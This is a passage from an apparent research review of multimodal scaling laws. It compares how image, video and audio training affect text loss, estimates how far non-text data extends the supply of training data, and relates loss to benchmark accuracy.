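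Comparisons within a single study avoid this problem, and the exponents differ much less. Shukor's exponents for plain text, captions and illustrated documents are all between 0.520 and 0.532. In Wu's models, the exponent for text with images is at most about 0.04 above or 0.03 below the one for plain text. Tong's exponent for images is 0.10 below the one for text in dense models and 0.05 below it in sparse models. Khandelwal's exponent for vision data is equal to the one for text or 0.03 below it, depending on which alpha one uses, and the exponent for audio is 0.12 above the one for text.

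Shukor's and Tong's results hardly conflict. Both teams found that, for text in dense models, model size and training data should grow at nearly equal rates. Tong's lower exponent applies to generating images, which Shukor's models can't do.

Tong's and Khandelwal's results for images conflict. Both teams trained models to generate images, but only Tong's team found that image data needs to grow much faster than text data. This faster growth could be a property of images that Khandelwal's mixed vision loss hides, or a result of Tong's encoder. The audio studies also disagree, but SODA has no separate exponent for text, so there is no way to tell how much of its low exponent comes from the method.

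### An experiment that would separate the causes

A decisive test would use one dataset of text and captioned images, and one set of model sizes and compute budgets. It would need four versions of the image data, each with 256 tokens per image:

- discrete codes, which the model learns by predicting the next code
- the lists of numbers that those same codes stand for, which the model learns by removing noise
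- raw image patches, also learned by removing noise
- features from a pretrained encoder such as SigLIP 2, also learned by removing noise

The version with discrete codes and the version with those codes' lists of numbers differ only in their objective, while the three denoising versions differ only in their encoding. If the exponent a for images changes with the objective, next-token and denoising studies are measuring different things. If it falls only with the pretrained encoder, Tong's result is mostly specific to SigLIP 2. If it stays below the text exponent by a similar amount in all four versions, images do need faster growth in data than text.

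The text and its tokenizer would stay the same throughout, so the text exponent would serve as a control. If changing the image encoding shifted the text exponent as much as the image exponent, researchers would have to suspect interference between the modalities or noise in the fits.

The team would also have to tune the learning rate for each model size, keep the warmup short and let the rate decay fully in every run. They could then calculate the exponent a with and without embedding parameters in the model size, using both the IsoFLOP method and a fitted formula, and resample the runs to get error bars. Repeating the grid with sparse models would show whether model design changes the exponent.

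An experiment with six compute budgets from 10^19 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, seven model sizes at each budget, four versions of the images and three random seeds would take 504 runs and about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, or about half the training compute of Llama 3 8B. This total excludes tuning and sparse models. Over this range of budgets, a gap of 0.10 between the text and image exponents would change the ratio between the best model sizes for text and images by a factor of about 1.8, which three seeds might be enough to detect. A gap of 0.05 would change the ratio by a factor of about 1.3, and detecting it would probably require more seeds or a wider range of budgets.

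## Whether adding images and video helps or harms text

The exponents describe how model size and data should grow together, but they don't measure whether adding images makes a model better or worse at predicting text. Several teams have tested this by training similar models with and without images or video. Their results seem to conflict, partly because the teams kept different variables constant.

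Suppose a developer trains a model on 100 billion text tokens and 30 billion image tokens. There are three ways to compare it with a text-only model. The text-only model can train on the same 100 billion text tokens, in which case the mixed run uses 30 percent more compute and any difference in text loss comes from the added data. It can instead train on 130 billion text tokens, which makes the total number of tokens equal. Or the two runs can use equal compute, with the best model size chosen for each. If both models are the same size, the second and third comparisons are nearly the same.

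If a model trained on text and images does worse on text than a text-only model trained on the same amount of text, the images are interfering. If the two models were matched on total tokens or compute instead, the images may be harmless, because the mixed model was trained on less text.

### Equal text tokens

Tong and colleagues trained one model on 520 billion text tokens and others on the same amount of text plus 520 billion multimodal tokens. They measured perplexity on held-out web pages from DCLM, the source of their training text, and on Notes, an in-house collection less similar to that text.

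On DCLM, the model trained on text and raw video did slightly better than the one trained on text alone. Adding a mixture of video, captioned images and action-labelled video made results only slightly worse than text alone, while adding captioned web images from the MetaCLIP dataset gave the worst results. The ranking was the same on Notes, but every mixture did worse relative to text alone than it had on DCLM. The team therefore warn that multimodal training may slightly weaken a model on text unlike its training data.

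They blame the captions for the harm, since the raw video came without text and did no damage on DCLM. To measure how far captions differ from ordinary web text, they took 100,000 samples from each source, used an embedding model to turn each sample into a list of numbers, and compared the averages. The cosine distance from DCLM (zero means the averages point the same way) was 0.196 for MetaCLIP's original captions, 0.215 for stock-photo captions and 0.286 for captions rewritten by a model. They report that the more distant captions did more harm to text, especially on Notes. But this compares only three sources, and training on the captions without the images would test the explanation more directly.

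*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* gives the caption explanation mixed support. One set of runs kept text at 50 billion tokens and increased training on writing image captions from zero to 200 billion tokens. Text perplexity got slightly worse, which the paper also attributes to the captions' wording. Adding the same amounts of image-generation training made little difference. In another set, nine models each trained on 500 billion text tokens and 500 billion image tokens, with captioning making up between 5 and 45 percent of the total. Text perplexity should have risen with the share of captioning if learning to write captions harmed text, but it stayed between 15.98 and 16.06 with no trend. This evidence isn't decisive, because the rest of the image data consisted of image-generation examples, which also come with captions.

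The same paper tested different kinds of images, each time with 50 billion text tokens and 50 billion image tokens. Compared with text alone, perplexity fell by 0.211 when the images were plain coloured backgrounds. It rose by 0.052 with video and by 0.075 with natural photographs. Video slightly harmed text here but slightly helped it in Tong's experiment. Both effects are tiny. At a perplexity of about 20, a rise of 0.075 is less than 0.004 nats, or a little over 0.1 percent of the loss. That is smaller than the difference Khandelwal's team saw between random seeds, and these runs all used one seed, so the disagreement over video may be noise.

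How the model shares its parameters has a larger effect. When the images were plain backgrounds, a model that used the same network for everything had a text perplexity 0.272 higher than a model trained on text alone. With separate feed-forward networks for text and images, it was 0.211 lower. Using the same data and compute, Tong and colleagues found that separating these networks cut text perplexity from 15.93 to 15.13, a drop in loss of about 0.05 nats. Their data-composition runs all had separate networks, so the finding that video does no harm may not apply to a fully shared model.

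### Equal total tokens

Models get worse at text when images replace some of the text in their training data. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* reports a series of models trained on 1 trillion tokens each. Text made up between 10 and 90 percent of the tokens, and the rest was divided equally between captioning and generating images.

| Share of text | Text perplexity | Average score on 11 language benchmarks (%) |
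|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19.27 | 41.9 |
| 20% | 17.51 | 44.5 |
| 40% | 16.31 | 45.8 |
| 50% | 15.98 | 46.6 |
| 70% | 15.68 | 47.0 |
| 80% | 15.57 | 46.9 |
| 90% | 15.48 | 48.1 |

Each doubling of text's share of the training data lowered the loss by less than the one before: 0.096 nats from 10 to 20 percent, 0.071 from 20 to 40 and 0.046 from 40 to 80. A text-only scaling law also has diminishing returns, so a shortage of text may explain most of the pattern without any interference from images. Cutting text's share from 90 to 70 percent raised the loss by only 0.013 nats, and cutting it from 90 to 50 percent raised it by 0.032.

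Text performance fell by a similar amount in a larger pair of runs, which trained 13.5-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts models on 2 trillion tokens. Text perplexity was 11.67 when text made up 70 percent of the data. It was 11.97, a loss about 0.025 nats higher, when text made up 50 percent and the difference went to image generation.

### Equal compute and the compensation rule

Wu and colleagues asked how much more compute a mixed run needs to match the text loss of a text-only run. They compared mixtures with r multimodal tokens for each text token, where r was 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. For each mixture, they took the lowest text loss at each level of C_text, the compute spent on text tokens, and fitted the curve

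L = E + (K_r/C_text)^g

The floor, E, and the exponent, g, are the same for every mixture. Only K_r depends on r, and a smaller K_r means that the model needs less text compute to reach a given loss. Solving for compute gives

C_text = K_r × (L − E)^(−1/g)

If the mixed and text-only runs reach the same loss, the factor containing L cancels, so the mixed run needs K_r/K_0 times as much text compute as the text-only run. The fitted ratios are 0.952, 0.915 and 0.899 for r = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Multiplying them by 1 + r to include the multimodal tokens gives total compute about 4.7, 9.8 and 16.9 percent above that of the text-only run. For a text-only run of 10^20 FLOP and r = 0.2, the matching mixed run would use 9.15 × 10^19 FLOP on text and 1.83 × 10^19 on multimodal data.

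The ratios are below 1, so the rule implies that multimodal data slightly helps text for a given amount of text compute. If multimodal data had no effect on text, the ratios would all be 1 and the extra compute would be 10, 20 and 30 percent. The extra compute comes entirely from processing the additional tokens.

Part of that benefit may come from the training procedure. Each step in Wu's runs used the same number of tokens, regardless of type. A mixed model therefore took more steps than a text-only model to train on the same amount of text, so it was further past its warmup at that point.

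The rule also can't show whether the percentages change with scale, because sharing E and g between mixtures forces them to be the same at every target loss. And because the rule uses the best model size for each mixture, a developer who fixes the model size or the amount of text may not match the text-only loss.

Tong and colleagues also compared mixed and text-only models by compute. At 10^21 FLOP, their dense multimodal model had a perplexity of 13.3 on DCLM, compared with 13.6 for text alone. Among mixture-of-experts models, the text-only model did better, with 12.0 compared with 12.3 for the multimodal model. They do not say explicitly whether the budget includes image tokens. It probably doesn't, because the multimodal models also roughly matched models trained only to generate images, which would be surprising if text and images shared the budget. If it doesn't, this is another comparison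 at equal text tokens, with differences of about 0.02 nats in opposite directions.

### Replacing the images with padding

Adding images usually adds text too, as captions or documents, which makes it hard to tell which of them affects the model. In *More Than Seeing*, Wu and colleagues separate the two with a padding experiment. They trained pairs of models on the same text in the same order, one model with images and the other with padding, at a mixture ratio of 0.3.

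At equal model size and compute, models trained with padding had a loss on plain text between 0.095 percent lower and 0.128 percent higher than models trained with images. The average difference was 0.006 percent. The fitted floors for the loss were 1.829 nats with images and 1.831 with padding, and the loss fell with compute at the same rate in both cases. Average scores on 15 general language benchmarks were also close.

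Both models in each pair were trained on the captions and documents, so the experiment doesn't measure how much text performance suffers relative to text-only training. But it helps explain the compensation rule, which comes from models of the same sizes trained on the same amounts of data. At a ratio of 0.3, the rule implies a reduction of about 10 percent in text compute. If padding does just as well as images, the images can't be responsible for this reduction, and it must come from the accompanying text, the extra training steps or an error in the fit. Wu's multimodal data included illustrated documents, whose text is probably closer to ordinary prose than captions are, while Tong's had none. This might be why the accompanying text seemed to help in Wu's study and harm in Tong's.

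### Text-only spatial reasoning

Wu and colleagues trained all their models on the same amount of text, and average accuracy on 16 text benchmarks was about the same at every mixture ratio and model size. But models trained with images did better than text-only models on written questions about mazes and maps. The difference was marginal for the two smallest models but much greater for the largest, which had 3 billion active parameters.

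The padding experiment shows that captions describing where things are can't fully explain that result. Wu and colleagues tested models trained with images and models trained with padding on 15 text-only spatial benchmarks. At 3 billion parameters, the model trained with images scored 44.3 percent and the one trained with padding scored 39.9 percent. The models trained with images scored higher at five of the six sizes, but the gap didn't grow steadily with size. It was 3.6 points at 128 million parameters and only about 1.2 at 590 million and 874 million.

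The gains were also limited to some tasks. Averaged over the training of the largest model, images added about 3 points on locating objects, 3 on navigation and 5 on planning. On spatial relations, geometry and physical common sense, the average difference was at most 0.6 points in either direction. In Blocksworld, where the model must plan moves to stack blocks in a given order, the final score was 27.6 percent with images and 21.0 percent with padding. The individual gaps are uncertain because there was only one pair of models at each size, but it is fairly likely that images taught the models something about space that they could use without seeing a picture.

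### Do the negative transfer coefficients contradict this?

Khandelwal and colleagues' fitted law is less favourable to text than Wu's result. It has a negative transfer coefficient from vision to text, and the two results still conflict when compared on the same terms. At a ratio of 0.3, Khandelwal and colleagues' formula multiplies the effective number of parameters for text by about 0.90 and the effective number of text tokens by about 0.88. Text therefore needs 1/(0.90 × 0.88), or about 1.26, times as much compute to reach a given loss as it would alone, compared with 0.90 times in Wu's result.

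The table converts both results into the extra total compute needed to match a text-only model.

| Multimodal tokens per text token | Wu and colleagues | If multimodal data had no effect on text | Khandelwal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.7% | 10% | 21% |
| 0.2 | 9.8% | 20% | 42% |
| 0.3 | 16.9% | 30% | 64% |

Uncertainty about the transfer coefficient doesn't explain the gap either. Excluding Khandelwal's largest models halves the coefficient but increases the estimated loss of capacity, so the combined penalty at a ratio of 0.3 would still be about 63 percent.

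The two results are much closer in loss than in compute. At equal text tokens and model size, Khandelwal's law implies that multimodal data at a ratio of 0.3 raises the part of the text loss above the floor by about 4 percent, while Wu's rule implies a reduction of about 2 percent. For a model half a nat above the floor, the difference is about 0.03 nats. It looks large in compute only because text loss falls slowly as compute grows.

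The most likely reason for the remaining conflict is that the models had different tasks. Khandelwal's models predict image codes with the same parameters they use for text, while Wu's models take images only as input. In a control run in *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, a model that processed images without any training loss on them closely matched the text-only baseline, which fits this explanation. Tong's models do generate images, but the dense ones have separate feed-forward networks for them and did slightly better than models trained on text alone. The sparse ones, whose experts can process both images and text, did slightly worse. Retraining Khandelwal's models on the same image codes with the image loss switched off would test the explanation directly, because the penalty should disappear if predicting images causes it.

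### What a forecaster may assume about the cost to text

The effect of adding images on text performance depends on whether the developer is short of compute or text. A developer with plenty of compute but limited text can add images without removing any text, so the relevant comparison is between models trained on the same number of text tokens. In the studies that give figures, adding images changes text loss by at most about 1 percent in either direction. A reasonable default is to assume no effect, perhaps with a small increase in text loss for models that share all their parameters between text and images or train on captions very unlike ordinary text.

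If compute is the limit, images displace text and text performance suffers. For a mixture with 0.3 multimodal tokens per text token, a forecaster could take 30 percent extra compute as the central estimate for matching a text-only model, with Wu's 17 percent as the favourable case and Khandelwal's 64 percent as the unfavourable one. If the developer keeps the original budget instead, the text loss above the floor would be roughly 5 percent higher in the central case, 3 percent higher in the favourable case and 10 percent higher in the unfavourable one, based on the exponent of 0.198 from *More Than Seeing*. For a model half a nat above the floor, that is an increase of 0.015 to 0.05 nats.

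These estimates shouldn't be applied to mixtures that are mostly images. In the trillion-token runs, cutting text from 50 to 10 percent of the data raised text loss by 0.19 nats. The estimates also assume that the model trains on text and images from the start, since training a finished text model on images can cause it to forget some of what it learned. None of these comparisons used a model close to the size of a leading commercial one. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, whose largest models have 13.5 billion parameters, warns that the point at which text and images begin to compete may move at much larger scales.

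## How far images, video and audio extend the supply of training data

A developer who runs short of text could keep training on images, video and audio. Forecasters care whether this works because, under a Chinchilla-type law, the stock of data limits how much training compute is worth using. Published estimates suggest that other kinds of data could multiply the stock by two, three or ten. All of these estimates convert each image or second of video into a number of text tokens, then count those tokens as if they were text. The experiments on mixed training give little support for treating them as equivalent to text.

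### From a stock of data to a limit on compute

If the best ratio is 20 training tokens per parameter, a developer with D tokens should train a model with N = D/20 parameters. Putting this into C ≈ 6ND gives

C = 6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3 × D²

The limit on training compute grows with the square of the data because more tokens also justify a larger model. Three times the data allows nine times the compute. A stock of 300 trillion tokens would suit a model with 15 trillion parameters and a training run of 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP, about 2,700 times the compute Chen's team estimates for Kimi K2.5.

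*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) uses the same relation in reverse, to predict how many tokens a given compute budget will need. It also considers over-training, which makes data run out sooner. With k tokens per parameter, a developer runs out of D tokens at a compute of 6D²/k, so using 100 tokens per parameter instead of 20 exhausts the data with a fifth of the compute.

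A developer can go past the limit by enlarging the model without adding data, but each further unit of compute then lowers the loss by less.

### How much usable text there is

To estimate the size of the web, Villalobos and colleagues measured how often 100 chosen words occur in a large sample of web pages, then looked up how many results Google reports for each. For example, if a word appears on one page in 1,000 and Google reports 250 million results, its index holds about 250 billion pages. Their median estimate was also 250 billion, with a 95 percent interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token covers about four bytes, so these central values give about 440 trillion tokens. The team's full simulation, which allows for the uncertainty in each value, gives a median of 510 trillion and an interval from 130 trillion to 2,100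 trillion.

Much of this text is too poor to use. Based on earlier filtering experiments, Villalobos and colleagues judge that developers can train on 10 to 40 percent of it without much loss of quality. They multiply that amount by three to five because a model can learn from the same text more than once. For example, keeping a fifth of 510 trillion tokens and counting it three times gives 306 trillion. Their 2024 summary puts this "effective stock" at around 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Under the formula, that tenfold range in data corresponds to a hundredfold range in compute, from 3 × 10^27 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP.

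The estimate of 300 trillion tokens already includes repeated passes over the same text, so multiplying it for extra passes would count them twice. It is based on only about 60 to 100 trillion tokens of distinct, usable text.

If datasets keep growing as they have, the team expect developers to use the full stock between 2026 and 2032 (an 80 percent interval), with a median of 2028. They expect the largest training run to use about 5 × 10^28 FLOP by then, which is about what the formula gives for a stock of 400 trillion tokens. If developers train on five times the usual number of tokens per parameter, the date becomes 2027.

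These dates are uncertain. The 2022 version of the study predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. It assumed that about half of the good data had to come from curated sources such as books and scientific papers, which gave only about 10 trillion tokens. The forecast moved four years later after other work showed that carefully filtered web pages could do better than curated text and that repetition did less harm than the team had assumed.

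### Converting pictures and video into text tokens

Dataset size has no universal unit. Researchers count tokens for text, pictures for image models and clips for video models (Our World in Data, 2026). To compare pictures with text, Villalobos and colleagues estimated how many text tokens hold as much useful information as one picture. They took about three tokens as the minimum, from Henighan's experiments, and the hundreds of tokens that image encoders often use as the maximum. The geometric mean is about 30. Ten trillion pictures, roughly what people take in ten years, would then hold as much useful information as 300 trillion text tokens.

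Their estimate of 1,350 trillion tokens for video does not follow from the inputs they describe. YouTube users upload more than 500 hours of video every minute, or about 10 trillion seconds in ten years. YouTube carries about 7 percent of internet traffic, so the team scale this up to roughly 140 trillion seconds for the whole internet. At 30 tokens per second, that would be over 4,000 trillion tokens. The published figure corresponds to about 10 tokens per second.

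Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the Villalobos study, collected several other possible exchange rates in a 2024 forecast. The table applies them to the same 10 trillion pictures.

| Basis for the exchange rate | Text tokens per picture | Stock (trillions of tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| What a 32-pixel picture adds to its description, from Henighan's study | 2 to 4 | 20 to 40 |
| A compact encoder with 32 codes per picture | 22 | 220 |
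| The geometric mean described above | 30 | 300 |
| OpenAI's charge for a picture in GPT-4o, June 2024 | 255 | 2,550 |
| A larger encoder with 256 codes per picture | 290 | 2,900 |
| Chameleon-34B, a multimodal model | 1,024 | 10,240 |

The choice of exchange rate alone changes the stock by a factor of several hundred. Epoch used a central value of 22 text tokens per image, with a range of 2 to 290 that it called extremely rough. The 22 comes from comparing storage sizes. The compact encoder turns an image into 32 codes, each of which is one of 2,048 possibilities and takes 11 bits to store. A text token from a typical vocabulary takes 16 bits, so an image takes as much storage as 32 × 11/16 = 22 text tokens. But storage size doesn't measure how much a model can learn. For a language model with a loss of 2 nats per token, only about 3 of a text token's 16 bits are unpredictable, and there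 is no reason to expect the same proportion for images.

The conversion also understates the compute needed, which depends on how many tokens the model processes. If a picture counts as 22 text tokens but takes 256 to process, the model uses almost 12 times as much compute on it as on the text it is supposed to replace.

### Epoch AI's forecasts

Epoch AI concluded in 2024 that images, video and audio would plausibly triple the data available for training, and that pictures and video might each contribute as much as text. But its central assumptions, which were 500 trillion tokens of text, 10 trillion pictures and 10 trillion seconds of video, imply a smaller increase. At 22 tokens per picture or second of video, the pictures and video together add 440 trillion tokens. Audio adds another 50 to 100 trillion. The total is about 1,000 trillion tokens, twice the text alone, which raises the limit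 on compute fourfold, compared with the tenfold increase Epoch gives.

The two studies also estimate the internet's total video differently. Villalobos's team divided YouTube's total by its 7 percent share of traffic, which multiplied it by about 14. Epoch thought the whole internet probably held little more video than YouTube, partly because YouTube's share of traffic was already so large. This difference matters as much as most of the disagreements over exchange rates.

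Epoch forecast that 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion effective tokens would be available by 2030, allowing for uncertainty in the stocks, quality, repetition and encoding of data. That would be enough for training runs of 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. The formula gives 4.8 × 10^28 to 1.2 × 10^32 FLOP for the same token range. The difference comes from rounding. Epoch also states the range as 450 trillion to 23,000 trillion tokens, for which the formula gives 6.1 × 10^28 to 1.6 × 10^32 FLOP.

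Epoch expected electricity and chips, rather than data, to be the first obstacles, limiting the largest runs to about 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030. A run of that size would need about 820 trillion tokens under the 20-to-1 rule, which is more than the central estimate of the text stock but less than its upper limit.

A year later, *AI in 2030*, a 2025 Epoch AI report commissioned by Google DeepMind, gave a higher estimate for other kinds of data. With existing tokenizers, it said, multimodal data might increase the public stock "10x or more". The estimate could have risen even if the number of pictures had not. At 256 tokens per picture and per second of video, 10 trillion pictures and 10 trillion seconds of video make about 5,100 trillion tokens, roughly ten times the text. Epoch's estimate was conditional on training with this data improving valuable abilities by a comparable amount. Epoch noted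 that models still did worse at questions about pictures than at harder questions in text, and was unsure whether developers would keep scaling multimodal data beyond the near term.

The 2025 report still put the stock of public text at 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens and projected that developers would use it up before 2030 if current trends continued. It gave more weight to synthetic data than the 2024 forecast did. The ten newest entries in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, an index of its research, run up to November 2026. They deal mostly with chips, spending and computing capacity, and none revises the estimate of the data stock. Stanford University's annual AI Index report also still cites 2026 to 2032 as the period in which text could run out, according to Data Stewards' *AI summer data winter*.

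So far, developers have used far less multimodal data than the amounts in these forecasts. *Caption First, VQA Second* (Zou, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compares successive models from the Chinese developer Alibaba. The text models Qwen2, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 trained on 7, 18 and 36 trillion tokens. The corresponding models that also take in images trained on 1.4, 4.1 and 2.2 trillion multimodal tokens, so the newest used about half as many as its predecessor. Text datasets have grown by a factor of about 2.7 a year, according to Epoch. At that rate, a dataset of 36 trillion tokens would reach 300 trillion in a little over two years. Multimodal datasets have not grown as steadily, and a shortage of images is unlikely to be the reason.

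### Repeated and generated text

The best-known evidence on repeating text comes from Muennighoff and colleagues (2023). According to Villalobos and colleagues, that study found that repeating data or adding computer code could make up for a cut of up to 75 percent in the available text, which corresponds to about four passes through the remaining quarter. Each further pass adds less than the one before. Muennighoff and colleagues estimated that repetition could multiply a dataset's effective size by at most 3 to 15. Villalobos and colleagues lowered the upper figure to 5, because reaching 15 would take an impractical number of passes and developers typically make between one and four.

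Even a factor of three may be too high for mixture-of-experts models if they overfit repeated text sooner, as Khandelwal's team suggest. If repetition only doubled the usable text, 100 trillion distinct tokens would count as 200 trillion instead of 300 trillion, and the limit on compute would fall from 2.7 × 10^28 to 1.2 × 10^28 FLOP.

The top of Epoch AI's range depends heavily on how repeated data is counted. To show how 20,000 trillion tokens could be possible, Epoch starts with 2,000 trillion text tokens and 4,000 trillion visual tokens, doubles both for growth by 2030, discards 80 percent and makes ten passes through the rest. This comes to 24,000 trillion, counting every pass as equal to the first. If the ten passes counted as only five for text and about two for visual data (the limit in Khandelwal's fit), the total would be 7,200 trillion. The limit on compute would then fall from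 1.7 × 10^32 to 1.6 × 10^31 FLOP.

Developers can also use models to write new training data. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's models were generating around 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or more than 36 trillion a year. Simply training on such output can make later models worse, so the more promising uses are in mathematics and programming, where software can check each answer and discard the wrong ones. Epoch AI gives the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which turned tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems into trillions of tokens for training its R1 model.

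Synthetic data takes compute to generate. In its 2024 forecast, Epoch considered a model with N parameters that generates text for a new model trained with ten times the compute. The new model would have √10, or about 3.2, times as many parameters, so training it would take about 19N operations per token. To produce good enough text, the older model would have to reason step by step, which raises the compute it uses from 2N to about 20N operations per token. Generating the data would therefore take about as much compute as training on it. If this works, developers could get past a limit on data by using roughly twice the compute, but Epoch called the calculation speculative.

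### Redundant frames and private pictures

File sizes suggest that Epoch AI's central estimate for video is too high. Epoch counts a second of video and a still picture as 22 tokens each, but most of the frames in a second of video are nearly the same. It gives typical file sizes of 2 megabytes for a high-resolution picture and 1 gigabyte for an hour of video, or about 0.28 megabytes per second. By that measure, a second of video holds about a seventh as much information as a picture, and 10 trillion seconds of video would be worth about 30 trillion tokens instead of 220 trillion. File size is a crude measure, however, because video usually has a lower resolution and heavier compression.

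Villalobos and colleagues point out that the supply of video could grow almost without limit. Manufacturers made about 7 billion image sensors in 2020, and if all of them recorded continuously for a year, they would produce around 1,000 times the existing stock. Most of that footage would show little happening. Data from astronomy and genetics has the same problem. It amounts to about 10^18 tokens at face value, far more than text, pictures and video combined, but Epoch notes that at most 0.4 percent of the human genome varies between people.

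Tokens can also be redundant when they describe pictures the model has already trained on. Zou and colleagues trained three models with about 3 billion parameters on the same images and the same total number of tokens. The first model's text consisted of captions and of questions and answers about the images, the second's had captions in place of the questions, and the third's had new questions written from captions. Their average scores on tests of image understanding were 0.602, 0.597 and 0.605, respectively. Writing questions about a captioned picture therefore adds tokens but seems to add almost no knowledge.

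Speech is the part of a video most likely to help with text. Villalobos's team put speech at no more than four or five tokens per second. If all 10 trillion seconds of video contained continuous speech, transcripts would add at most 40 to 50 trillion tokens, or up to a tenth of the text on the indexed web. Podcasts would add much less, around 1.5 trillion tokens from the roughly 350 billion seconds that Epoch counts. Transcripts are real text, so they avoid the problem of exchange rates, though many would be repetitive small talk.

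None of these estimates properly accounts for access. The figure of 10 trillion pictures is an estimate of how many people take in ten years, and many of those stay on phones. The video estimate is based on YouTube, which Google owns, so other developers may not be able to use it. For text, Epoch lists licensing agreements between OpenAI and Stack Overflow, *The Atlantic*, *TIME* and Vox Media but doesn't say how much text they cover. It expects copyright to have little effect on the total amount of text, but a larger effect on books and reputable news. Including text from closed platforms and messaging apps might raise the stock to 3,000 trillion tokens. Villalobos's team think developers are unlikely to use most of that text, because of privacy, poor quality and the number of companies that control it, and even the full amount would delay a shortage by only about a year and a half.

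### Does a video token replace a text token?

More images clearly help models predict images, and if Tong's team are right about how fast the need for them grows, image models may use up much of the visual data. To forecast language performance, we need to know whether the same data also lowers the loss on text. Experiments that kept the amount of text fixed give a rough answer.

*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* reports runs that added 50 billion image tokens to 50 billion text tokens. If an image token were as useful as a text token, the corrected Chinchilla formula predicts that text loss would be about 0.057 nats lower than with text alone. With photographs or video, it was instead very slightly higher, which fairly clearly rules out full substitution. But if each image token were worth a tenth of a text token, the gain would be only about 0.009 nats, which is no larger than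 the difference between random seeds and so would be hard to detect.

Wu's padding experiment can detect smaller effects. If each multimodal token were worth a tenth of a text token, adding 0.3 multimodal tokens per text token should have lowered the text loss by up to about 0.07 percent compared with padding. The average difference was less than a tenth of that, although some pairs of models differed by more. Khandelwal's transfer coefficient from vision to text is negative, which would put the value slightly below zero. A tenth of a text token is therefore a reasonable upper limit, and zero is a better central estimate. Wu's team did find gains on written spatial tasks, but they are too narrow to change these estimates.

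The table gives an illustrative calculation, not a published estimate, of how much this matters. It starts with an effective text stock of 300 trillion tokens, adds other data at different values and applies C = 0.3D². The columns assume that other data amounts to 1, 3.2 or 9 times the text, the ratios implied by Epoch's 2024 inputs, the Villalobos study and Epoch's 2025 report. It also assumes that filtering and repetition affect all kinds of data equally.

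| Value of a token of other data, in text tokens | Other data equal to text | 3.2 times the text | 9 times the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution) | 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP | 2.7 × 10^28 | 2.7 × 10^28 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 × 10^28 | 4.7 × 10^28 | 9.7 × 10^28 |
| 0.5 | 6.1 × 10^28 | 1.8 × 10^29 | 8.2 × 10^29 |
| 1 (full substitution) | 1.1 × 10^29 | 4.8 × 10^29 | 2.7 × 10^30 |

Under full substitution, the limit ranges from 4 to 100 times the limit for text alone. But the first and last columns describe largely the same pictures and videos. Epoch's 2024 forecast counts each as 22 tokens, while existing encoders turn each into hundreds. The upper limit of a tenth applies to tokens as models process them, so it belongs with the last column, where it gives about 10^29 FLOP. Counting the tokens in the first column at full value gives nearly the same result. For language, a forecaster could therefore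 take 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP as the central case and about 10^29 as the optimistic one, before allowing for uncertainty in the text stock.

A larger stock of training data delays a shortage only modestly. If datasets grow by a factor of 2.7 a year, doubling the effective stock delays the shortage by about eight months, and multiplying the stock by ten delays it by about two years and four months.

### Training past the limit

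A developer who reaches the limit can still enlarge the model. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that, with text fixed at 300 trillion tokens, this could bring the equivalent of up to two more orders of magnitude of balanced scaling before progress levels off, but would require two to three orders of magnitude more compute.

The corrected Chinchilla formula suggests that a shortage of text would do little to slow progress at first. At 2 × 10^29 FLOP, the amount Epoch thought feasible by 2030, a developer with only 300 trillion tokens would train a model with about 110 trillion parameters on fewer than three tokens per parameter. That is more than seven times the compute for which 300 trillion tokens would be optimal, but the predicted loss is only about 0.0007 nats above that of the best run with unlimited text. About 20 percent of the compute is wasted, in that a run with unlimited text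 could reach the same loss with that much less. The constants come from far smaller runs, and very large models may gain less from repeated text, so the true waste could be greater. Still, images and video would probably add little as a replacement for text at this stage. At 2.7 × 10^30 FLOP, the formula puts the waste at about three quarters, so a real substitute for text would be worth about as much as four times the compute.

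## What lower loss says about ability, and how forecasts use it

To forecast ability from training compute, a forecaster has to predict loss from compute, test scores from loss, and what a model can do for its users from test scores. Training on several kinds of data makes all three predictions less reliable. Predicting loss now depends on the mixture of data and on exponents that researchers have measured inconsistently. Predicting test scores is harder because a multimodal model has several losses, and a question about a chart may depend on more than one of them. Predicting what the model can do for users is harder because a good average score on images can hide poor results on the kind a user has, such as screenshots or scanned forms.

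### From loss to test scores in text models

Gadre and colleagues worked out the second inference for text alone. They compared each model's loss on held-out web text with its average error on 17 tests, and fitted

error = ε − k × exp(−γ × L)

where ε is the error of a model with a very high loss, and k and γ are constants. Each equal reduction in loss multiplies the improvement over ε by the same factor. The team then joined this curve to their scaling law, so that compute predicts loss and loss predicts error. For a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the prediction was within one percentage point of the true average error, although that model took 20 times as much compute as all the runs used for the prediction.

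The method works for an average over many tests and for models trained on the same data, but errors on single tests were much harder to predict. Gadre's team also chose the 17 tests from a set of 46 by keeping those on which a model with only 154 million parameters already beat chance by 10 points. Their result therefore gives little evidence about abilities that appear only in large models, which forecasters often want to predict.

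### A close link in fine-tuned models

Multimodal models show an equally close link in at least one setting. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Law for Multimodal Large Language Model Supervised Fine-Tuning*, studied the stage in which developers take a finished language model, connect it to a vision encoder and train it on examples of questions with good answers. They did this with 60 language models of 50 million to 8 billion parameters, using the same 3.7 million examples. They tested each model after every 1,000 training steps, which gave 1,560 checkpoints, and fitted

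accuracy = Pmin + (Pmax − Pmin)/(1 + k × L^γ)

where L is the average training loss up to that point. With the fitted constants, a loss of 2 corresponds to an average accuracy of 16 percent, a loss of 1 to 35 percent and a loss of 0.5 to 61 percent. The curve explained 98 percent of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.98).

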